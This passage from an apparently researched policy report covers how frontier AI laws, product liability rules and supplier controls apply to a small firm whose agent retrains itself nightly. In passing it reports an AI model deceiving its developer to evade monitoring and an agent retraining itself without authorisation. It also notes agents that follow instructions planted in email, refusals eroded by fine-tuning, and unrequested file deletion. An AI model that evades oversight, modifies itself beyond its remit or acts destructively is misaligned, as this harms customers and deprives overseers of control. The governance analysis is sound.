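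*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) takes the broader view that a developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model apparently has to include the base model's compute. Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Alibaba's Qwen models, might then technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. This reading works only if the condition about the person's own compute adds nothing. There is an argument for that, because the condition refers back to the technical specifications of a frontier model, which include the original training run. But somebody else used that compute, and courts generally try to give every part of a definition some effect, so the narrower reading seems better.

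Curl also warns that it could let companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI fine-tune open-weight models and offer abilities at or near the frontier with little oversight.

New York uses the same wording as California, but its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Developers who plan a series of modifications together might therefore have to add up their compute, while strangers who each build on the previous one's upload would not. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, so many small research groups there would be exempt.

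The Illinois bill leaves out the words about the computing power the person has used. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications again include the original training run. If the phrase describes only the person's own training, the bill works like California's law. If it describes everything that went into the model, the founders become frontier developers the first time they train an adapter. Illinois legislators modelled the bill on the other two laws, which suggests they meant the same thing, but a court could also decide that the omission changes the definition.

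SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a clearer rule. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is close to the one-third fraction the European Commission later chose, but it is a fixed amount. The founders could work out without a lawyer that they would need about 6,800 years to reach it.

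The original text of New York's law also had a distillation test, which covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed this test and a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. New York now defines frontier models by compute alone.

### What the founders would owe

If an Illinois court did take the broad reading, the result would depend on what the firm does with its agent. The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Founders who run the agent at home don't deploy it, but those who sell access to it do. Uploading the altered weights also counts as deployment, because the definition includes making a model available for modification or copying.

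The report gives the developer's website, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It is short enough that two people could write it in an afternoon. Only large developers have to add assessments of catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer must also produce a new report for each "substantially modified version", a rule that is hard to apply to an agent that changes every night. The acts leave large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough, but a small developer has no framework and so no such standard. One night's adapter is presumably not a substantial modification, though a year of them might be.

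*More on SB 53* raises the related question of whether the original maker must update its report when someone else alters the model. With open weights, the maker may never learn of the change or who made it. The duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a version, so the more natural reading is that a maker need not report on versions it never deployed.

The duty to report incidents would rarely apply. An agent that retrains itself without being asked, like the one in Irregular's experiment, has arguably made an "unauthorized" modification of the model's weights, but this counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The acts define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,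 or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm from a model revealing one customer's accounts to another would be far below these thresholds.

All three acts reserve their penalties for large frontier developers, so the founders would not face them even if they ignored these requirements. The New York and Illinois acts also rule out private lawsuits over violations. A small firm therefore has little reason to worry about the uncertainty over who counts as a frontier developer, though it is worth resolving.

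### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, has the clearest tiers of duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July text requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to provide transparency and incident reports, while heavier duties apply to companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending. The spending test would exempt far more companies than the states' revenue test does, because few companies spend that much on AI. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte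 as a formal sponsor, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

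All three proposals concern frontier AI, so they are not aimed at developers like the two-person firm with its 32-billion-parameter model. Hashim and colleagues describe no special rule in any of them for open weights, derivative models or small developers. The July FRONTIER text raises the same question as the state laws about whose compute counts when founders retrain a model above 10^26 FLOP.

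Two provisions of the SAFE draft could matter more to such founders. The first would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Whether it applied to the founders would depend largely on whether "developer" includes someone who has retrained another company's model. The second is a power to demand human oversight, which is relevant because the founders' agent updates itself every night and nobody reviews the changes. But that power covers frontier models and was written with automated research at large laboratories in mind.

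The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The monitoring would gather information about capability trends, and a two-person firm could be part of such a trend without CAISI knowing that the firm exists.

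### Open weights in the summer of 2026

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models.

Obernolte and Trahan's long discussion draft of June 2026 was similarly cautious. IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026) mentions a few cybersecurity studies and reports on open-source models. The bill the two sponsors introduced seven weeks later kept the draft's core provisions on frontier oversight, with duties based on training compute and spending. Judging by the public record of these bills, Congress is choosing to study open models and to regulate large developers, whether or not those developers publish their weights.

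An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's could still greatly affect small developers by determining which models they can download. With open weights, the regulator would have only one chance to decide, because nobody can recall them after approval. A foreign maker could also publish its weights from abroad without asking an American regulator.

### China's rules for public services

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, with no threshold for compute, revenue or number of users. They do not cover companies, universities or research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

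Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider sends the local branch an application with its assessment report, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, test questions and list of blocked keywords. The local branch reviews these and passes them to the national office. Products that directly call a model already on file can use a simpler registration process.

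TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, describes what the assessment should include. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test the model's output, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate bank of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

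The refusal test could detect some of the damage that self-modification does. After storing some strategies, Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused only about half of harmful requests, so it would have failed the test badly if the questions had been similar. However, much of what Chinese regulators want models to refuse is political, and a model can keep refusing political requests while becoming more willing to write malicious code.

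Two other provisions of the 2024 document affect the firm's loop. Providers must repeat their own assessment after important updates to a model, though the document sets no amount of training that makes an update important. They must also let users opt out of having their input used for training, through a setting no more than four clicks from the main page. The firm trains on its customers' work every night, so it would have to exclude the work of any customer who opts out.

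The Interim Measures do not cover the private variant of the firm, because the founders offer nothing to the public. They cover the paid service if people in China can use it, and a two-person firm has the same obligations as a larger one. The founders may also have to file, but this is less certain because an agent that fills in spreadsheets has a weaker connection to public opinion than a chatbot does. If they do have to file, they probably can't use the lighter registration, because they retrain the model instead of only calling it. Chinese authorities may block the service of a firm outside China that does not comply.

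Uploading the altered weights seems to create no duty to file, because weights alone are not a service that generates content for the public. Whoever builds a public service from the weights has that duty. The 2024 document added an instruction that providers who build on someone else's foundation model use one that is already on file.

Chinese standards bodies have begun to address open models more directly. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open base model can pass to the models people build on it, and that releasing models openly makes it easier to train malicious ones. The framework is guidance and gives the founders no new duties.

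### Whether size is a sensible test

American lawmakers have said they spare small developers to limit their regulatory burden. California's legislature wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Congressman Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the act focuses on a handful of companies and not on startups. He added that smaller innovators could then spend their time building technology instead of dealing with red tape, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

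Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that frontier rules depend on features of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research or compute, and often address its procedures instead of the properties of individual models. This makes sense for a laboratory that trains many models and uses some of them only internally. But a two-person firm has hardly any procedures to inspect, and an agency that tried to read safety frameworks from thousands of such firms would have little time left for the laboratories.

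The objection to revenue and spending thresholds is that neither figure determines what an altered model can do. The same weights behave identically whether a company with $600 million in revenue runs them or two people do. Compute is a better guide, but developers can get around a compute threshold in several ways. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines distillation, longer reasoning, fine-tuning and enlarging an existing model. A small developer could use any of these. Curl suggests that California may have to count the teacher model's compute as well when a model is distilled, but admits that that compute would be difficult to trace.

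This objection gets stronger as open models improve. A large frontier developer has to publish its risk assessments when it releases an open-weight model. Anyone below the threshold can then download the weights, accidentally train away the refusals and sell access the following week. The original developer's report would still be online, describing safeguards that the altered model lacks.

California's act includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. But extending the present duties to all developers would be a poor solution to the harms that are most likely at the firm. Its founders would have to write about biological weapons and billion-dollar disasters, although their agent is more likely to leak a client's invoices or obey instructions in a stranger's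 email.

A rule based on the modification itself would fit those harms better. Colorado's SB 205, as enacted in 2024, does this in another area of AI law. It treats people who intentionally and substantially modify an AI system as developers, especially where the change creates new risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. It is hard to decide what counts as substantial, and the EU has not settled this for nightly training either.

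As a compromise, Curl proposes that California count all the compute behind a model but apply the duties only to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb and include the makers of AI applications. It might also include the two founders, since AI development is their entire business, unless "substantial" refers to the size of the business.

The California Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether the legislature should update the act's definitions. It must consider whether people can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute and revenue thresholds meet those criteria better than any test of what a model can do after someone has altered it.

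## Liability when a modified agent causes harm

A customer whose files the firm's agent had destroyed would have to rely on liability law, because the American frontier laws would not help them. Liability law makes people pay for certain harms they cause. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so it applies to two founders as it does to a large company. It mostly applies after harm has occurred, but the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to be careful beforehand.

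### The EU's new rules on defective products

*Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires.

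The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives 9 December, but the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), explains that a correction changed the date by a day.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. In a late-summer 2026 survey, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian blog post (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. Sweden's proposed law would start on 1 January 2027, after the deadline, according to *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges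 riksdag, 2026). In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person would have to sue under the old national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive defines software as a product, which settles a dispute among lawyers under the old rules. This applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. The provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as its manufacturer. The firm's paid service therefore falls under the directive.

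Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm from that behaviour. The founders' agent fits this description, so the founders would be liable for a harmful change the agent made without being asked, just as they would for one from the nightly loop.

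Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they supplied the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, such as an adapter that the manufacturer's scaffold trained. Control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so it probably extends to an agent that runs on a customer's computer but still fetches new adapters from the manufacturer.

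Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence looks weak for the founders, because researchers have published evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and testing a new adapter can reveal many faults. Finland does not allow it at all.

The directive defines a substantial modification for products where safety law sets no test. (The AI Act sets one for high-risk systems.) The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk. Continuous learning can have this effect, in which case the law treats the product as newly supplied on the day of the change.

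For the founders, this mainly affects time limits. Liability normally ends ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period. Such a modification might also bring an agent launched in the summer of 2026 under the new rules, once the agent has learned enough to count as a new product.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as its manufacturer. There is no one-third rule or other compute test. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This is fairly simple to prove for a bicycle with a new motor, but harder for a model with an adapter, because the adapter can influence everything the model writes. The modifier would probably have to remove the adapter, repeat the task and show that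 the original model makes the same mistake.

### Losses and developers outside the directive

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not create a claim by themselves.

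These limits matter a great deal for an agent that does office work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and explains that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. The directive therefore excludes most of the likely harms at the firm, such as a wrong payment, a leaked account or a lost business file. Data protection law gives people a separate claim for some leaks.

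The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption probably covers founders who publish an adapter purely as a hobby, in which case a company that builds the adapter into its product is liable for the adapter's defects. The exemption is more doubtful if the founders publish the adapter to attract customers to their paid service. Januschewsky tentatively argues that the business context of a free tool matters more than its price. It is also unclear whether an adapter alone is software or mere information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

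Founders who run the agent only at home have a complete defence, because they never placed it on the market or put it into commercial service. If the agent destroys a neighbour's files, the neighbour must prove fault under ordinary national law.

### Negligence and product liability in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law made by judges. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. One long-standing test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. If an update gate costs the firm $10,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 2% to 1%, it prevents an expected loss of $20,000 a year, so founders who leave it out are arguably negligent.

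Product liability requires a defect, and a claim about design often depends on whether a safer design was available. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot that a teenager had used before his death. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The ruling decided only that the claims could continue, and the case did not concern a model that a small developer had downloaded and retrained.

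The rule on components could decide whether the maker of an open-weight model is liable. The maker of a component is generally liable only if the component was itself defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the final product. A company that published its weights and has never heard of the firm that modified them did not help to build the agent. Under the traditional rule, a maker is also liable only if its product reaches the user without substantial change, though some courts hold makers responsible for changes they could foresee. Model makers certainly foresee fine-tuning, since many advertise it, but it is much harder to argue that they could foresee what an agent would do after 200 nights of training on its own work.

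Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The founders could still dispute that their agent caused the loss, or argue that the customer was partly to blame.

American tort law also usually leaves claims for purely financial losses to contract law, and courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as property damage. A business customer would probably have to sue the firm under their contract, which may limit what the firm owes.

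### A case of deleted files

One Monday night, the scaffold selects examples in which the agent deleted duplicate files and customers were pleased, and trains a new adapter on them. On Tuesday, a customer asks the agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes 3,000 files that were not duplicates.

In the EU, the customer's rights depend first on what was in the folder. A company has no claim under the directive and would rely on its contract or national negligence law. A private customer who lost family photographs can claim for the material loss, such as the cost of recovering them. A freelancer who kept photographs and invoices in the same folder can claim only for the photographs. If any of them can restore everything from a backup at no cost, there may be no loss to compensate.

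The private customer has a strong case against the firm. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and an agent that deletes thousands of files without being asked probably qualifies. The court must then presume that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The firm can try to rebut both presumptions, but it can't rely on a clause in its terms that excludes liability. It also can't avoid liability by blaming the downloaded model, because a manufacturer is responsible for the components it builds into its product.

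The model's maker has several defences. The fault probably did not exist when the maker released the weights, and it came from the firm's design. The exemption for free software may also protect the maker, although a company that publishes weights to promote its paid services is arguably engaged in commercial activity.

The directive counts a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. Because an open licence expressly permits modification, a literal reading would make the model's maker responsible for what thousands of strangers do to its weights. The better reading is that general permission to modify does not amount to control over a particular change. Otherwise the rule that makes an independent modifier liable would hardly ever apply to openly licensed software.

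The customer may receive less if their own carelessness contributed to the loss, for example if they approved the deletion after a clear warning. If some of the files belonged to the customer's clients, those clients may also have a claim against the customer.

Several records would help to settle these disputes:

| Question in dispute | Useful record |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | a log of its commands, kept where the agent cannot edit it |
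| Which version was running? | the identity of the adapter loaded on Tuesday morning |
| Did Monday's training cause the deletion? | Sunday's and Monday's adapters, the agent's memory, and a similar test folder |
| What did the agent learn from? | the examples selected on Monday night |
| What did the customer allow? | the customer's instructions, permissions and approvals |

An expert could load each adapter and repeat the task many times, since a model's replies vary. If the agent deleted the wrong files in 30 of 100 runs with Monday's adapter and in none with Sunday's, the training would be the likely cause. If it deleted them in three runs with Monday's and one with Sunday's, the difference would prove very little.

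The private customer does not have to prove which night's training was responsible, because the directive requires only a defect in the agent. Identifying the night matters more in a negligence claim, or if the firm tries to recover money from the model's maker.

A customer with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, and if the firm refuses, the court presumes a defect. But the duty covers only evidence the firm still has, and the directive contains no general duty to keep records, so a firm that overwrites its adapter every night may have little to disclose. This could still hurt the firm, because if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The firm would then have to rebut that presumption without its old adapters. Reed Smith notes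 that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make this presumption easier to obtain.

### Those who understand a model and those who control it

Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm. At present, the large laboratories are the natural target for regulation because they understand their models best and control what the models can do. If a model keeps changing while in use, some of that control passes to people who know much less about the model.

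In Wilf-Townsend's example, a laboratory takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry, and an insurance agent's everyday use then gradually and unintentionally makes the model discriminate. The insurance agent caused the change but could hardly have detected it. The laboratory would have known how to test for it but had no control over the insurance agent's use. The software company is somewhere in between, and Wilf-Townsend does not settle which of them should be liable.

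The two-person firm resembles the software company. Its customers influence the agent through the work they give it, but the founders chose to train the agent on that work every night and can stop. This control over training is a good reason to hold the founders liable ahead of their customers, even though the founders may not understand what an adapter has learned.

The dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. The maker of a model would answer for how it trained and released the model, the builder of a product for what the agent is allowed to do, and a user for deliberately misusing the agent. In one example, an agent proposes to delete an article, and the software around the agent determines whether it has permission and whether anyone can reverse the deletion.

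This answers part of Wilf-Townsend's concern. The founders can keep deleted files in a recycle bin for 30 days without understanding the model's 32 billion parameters. Permissions are less useful when the harm comes from what the agent writes, such as a biased assessment or a customer's figures that the model has memorised. Preventing those harms requires tests that a small firm may not know how to design.

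### Whether liability can replace oversight in advance

The case for relying on liability is that it leaves harmless developers alone. Regulators do not have to inspect thousands of agents or decide how much nightly training to allow, and developers can choose the cheapest effective precaution.

This works only if the founders expect to pay. Wilf-Townsend raises the problem of "judgment proof" people, who have too little money for a court to make them pay. Suppose the firm has $50,000 in assets and no insurance. The $10,000 gate still prevents $20,000 of expected harm a year, but it saves the founders at most 1% of $50,000, or $500. Liability therefore gives them almost no financial reason to install it. A federal liability clause like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft would have the same weakness.

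Insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that covered the whole $2 million would save $20,000 a year in expected claims if the founders installed the gate, and could offer them a lower premium. But it would have to verify that the gate worked and estimate the risk of an agent that changes every day. A firm with little to lose has little reason to buy much cover, so it would probably do so only if customers or the law required it, as the law commonly does for drivers.

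The directive does not require insurance, although the European Commission must report on its availability when it reviews the rules. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover lost data, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a German trade notice for insurance brokers, warns of gaps in existing cover. Member states may also set up schemes to compensate victims of insolvent firms. These would help the customer but would not by themselves make the founders more careful.

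Harm can also be hard to trace. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes an "accountability gap" where nobody can identify a responsible person, and notes that individuals can fine-tune a model on one GPU without any cloud provider's knowledge. A customer of the paid service at least knows whom to sue. Someone harmed by a product that contains an adapter from an anonymous uploader may be able to sue the product's maker, but a person who receives a damaging email from a stranger's home agent may never find the agent's owner. Many losses will also be too small to justify a lawsuit, although the directive allows others to bring claims on behalf of several injured people.

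A duty to keep records would help with proof. The firm could keep its adapters and command logs at little cost, and a law could reasonably require this of paid services that retrain themselves. However, the logs and training examples contain customers' emails, so keeping them for years creates a privacy risk. Records kept by the founders also would not help a victim who cannot find the founders.

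A presumption of fault would help people whose claims fall outside the directive, such as the neighbour with the destroyed files. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach. Lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

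A presumption would suit the paid service, whose founders know far more about the loop than any customer. It seems harsher on a hobbyist who keeps no logs and would have to prove that a nightly update was reasonable. A private owner also has no customer to demand insurance and no contract that requires records. The owner's main incentive to take care is the chance that a stranger will suffer a serious loss, trace it to the agent and find it worthwhile to sue.

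## What model makers, hosting sites and cloud companies can control

Someone harmed by a home agent may never find its owner, but the owner's suppliers are easier to find. One company trained the model, a hosting site distributed it, and a cloud company may have rented out the GPU that trains the adapters. Each has some power to withhold, test, record or withdraw what it supplies.

| | Refuse | Test | Record | Withdraw |
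|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, before release | can keep the weights or limit access | can test the model and retrained versions of it | knows who has early access | can cancel the release |
| Maker, after release | only through licence terms | can test derivatives that others publish | sees almost nothing of private use | cannot |
| Hosting site | can reject an upload or require a login | can test any model it hosts | knows the uploader and any base model the uploader names | can delete its own copy |
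| Cloud company renting out GPUs | can turn a customer away | rarely looks at the model | knows the account, payments and hours | can close the account |
| Managed training service | can reject a customer or a job | can test each adapter it trains | may also hold the training data | can close the account and delete its copy |
| The founders' own machine | only the founders | only the founders | only the founders | only the founders |

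### Promises before release

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included Meta, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), which have all released open-weight models, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek.

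The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which probably excludes the firm's base model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the Code acknowledges makers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release, and therefore encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

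Companies also write their own safety frameworks, and these vary widely. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral offered only a framework for moderating inputs. Meta had a fuller framework but released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against it. One company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

Few of these promises still help after a developer downloads the model, because by then the maker has either tested it or not. A promise to correct faults later is hard to keep, because a correction reaches only the people who choose to download it. Just Security reports more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Alibaba cannot install a correction in any of them. The two-person firm has a reason to avoid corrected weights, since its adapter fits only the model it downloaded and switching would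 probably mean repeating months of nightly training.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues adapts risk management to makers who will no longer control their models once the weights are released. It covers open-weight models at or near the frontier in risky abilities, but not the risk of AI escaping human control. Its main recommendation is to judge a model by what someone could turn it into. Before release, makers should attack their own weights, for example by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, and compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere.

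The framework distinguishes four kinds of downstream actor:

- **Ordinary users** leave the weights alone and rely on existing software and published tricks for getting around safeguards.
- **Skilled developers** have one machine and use public fine-tuning tools such as LoRA.
- **Professional teams** can retrain a whole model and build agents around it.
- **Well-resourced actors** have expertise, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

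The two founders are skilled developers, but an open release reaches all four groups at once, and a stronger group can do the difficult work for a weaker one. If a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. The framework would therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

The maker then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A green model's remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have altered, and the maker releases the weights in full. A yellow model needs extra safeguards and a restricted or gradual release, such as access for vetted researchers first. If the model is red, the maker suspends the release. If a model proves to be red after release, the maker can't take it back and has to rely on hosting sites and other parties to limit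 the harm.

The firm's 32-billion-parameter model is well behind the frontier, so it would fall outside the framework or, at most, into the green zone. Under the framework, people who adapt models should set up governance processes suited to their role, but the framework includes no procedure that two founders could follow.

Z.AI had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, while Z.AI tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top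 US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

Z.AI published the weights after the two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting flaws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art, although OpenAI competes with such models.

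The two-week delay was useful because it gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. But it could not make the safeguards last, because anyone could then download the weights and begin retraining them. For a small developer, the delay would have meant little more than a later release date.

### Safeguards that later training removes

Once a user has downloaded a model, the only safeguards they can't simply leave out are those the maker trained into the weights. Nobody yet knows how to make these withstand further training. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge often seem to hide it rather than remove it, and Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers defeated leading methods by retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. The firm trains on far more examples than that every night. Current tests can also make safeguards look more durable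 than they are, so makers may overestimate them.

The most promising defence is to filter hazardous material out of the original training data. Later training can't restore an ability that the model never learned, and filtered models have resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that their makers patched afterwards. But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that it finds in a document or through a search tool. Filtering also does little about the harms that are most likely at the firm, such as an agent forwarding a customer's inbox to a stranger, because they require no rare knowledge.

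### Licence terms and their enforcement

A maker can attach conditions to the weights, but most don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, a list of things users must not do with the model. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT covered 61.4%.

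These licences grant such broad rights that they leave little room for a separate list of forbidden uses. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards (the description pages that accompany the weights) do not mention it, and most Qwen models carry the Apache licence. Meta's Llama 3 licence is stricter. It requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek further permission, and forbids using Llama 3 to improve competing models, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025).

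A model maker would face several obstacles in enforcing a use policy. Chae and colleagues point out that American courts are often sceptical of terms that a user could have found only by following a link. It is also unclear whether copyright, which requires a human author, protects model weights. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) argues that people who pass a model on need not enforce its restrictions, and that the original developer may be unable to sue those who receive it. Businesses will probably still comply to avoid legal risk, but people with little to lose are the most likely to ignore the terms.

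No maker of an open-weight model seems to have won a court case over a use its licence forbids. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. Özcan and colleagues cite this as evidence of weak enforcement.

In one clearer case of enforcement, a co-founder of the hosting site Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing, saying that "political purposes" violated the terms of the underlying software. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed online.

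Better enforcement of use policies would make little difference to the firm, because these policies forbid purposes such as developing weapons, and the founders use their agent for office work. They could comply with every term while each night's training made the agent less safe.

### What hosting sites require and remove

Hugging Face holds more than two million models. Anyone with an account can upload one, and the site doesn't require a test first. Its content policy prohibits material that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' policy-tracking page, *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026). The site can remove content or suspend accounts, and it reserves the right to moderate other content as machine learning develops.

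Enforcement often follows outside complaints. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when journalists sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes, it removed only some of them. *Unmoderated by Design*, by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the group AI Forensics, then audited image tools on the site. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman, according to a senator's letter to Hugging Face on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

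These tools were relatively easy to identify because a moderator could try one and look at the picture, but an adapter that has lost its refusals looks like any other file of numbers. If the founders published an adapter that had memorised a customer's accounts, the site would probably learn of it only after someone extracted the figures and complained.

Deleting the file would then remove only one copy. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Its users organised an archive before the deadline, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the models on Hugging Face.

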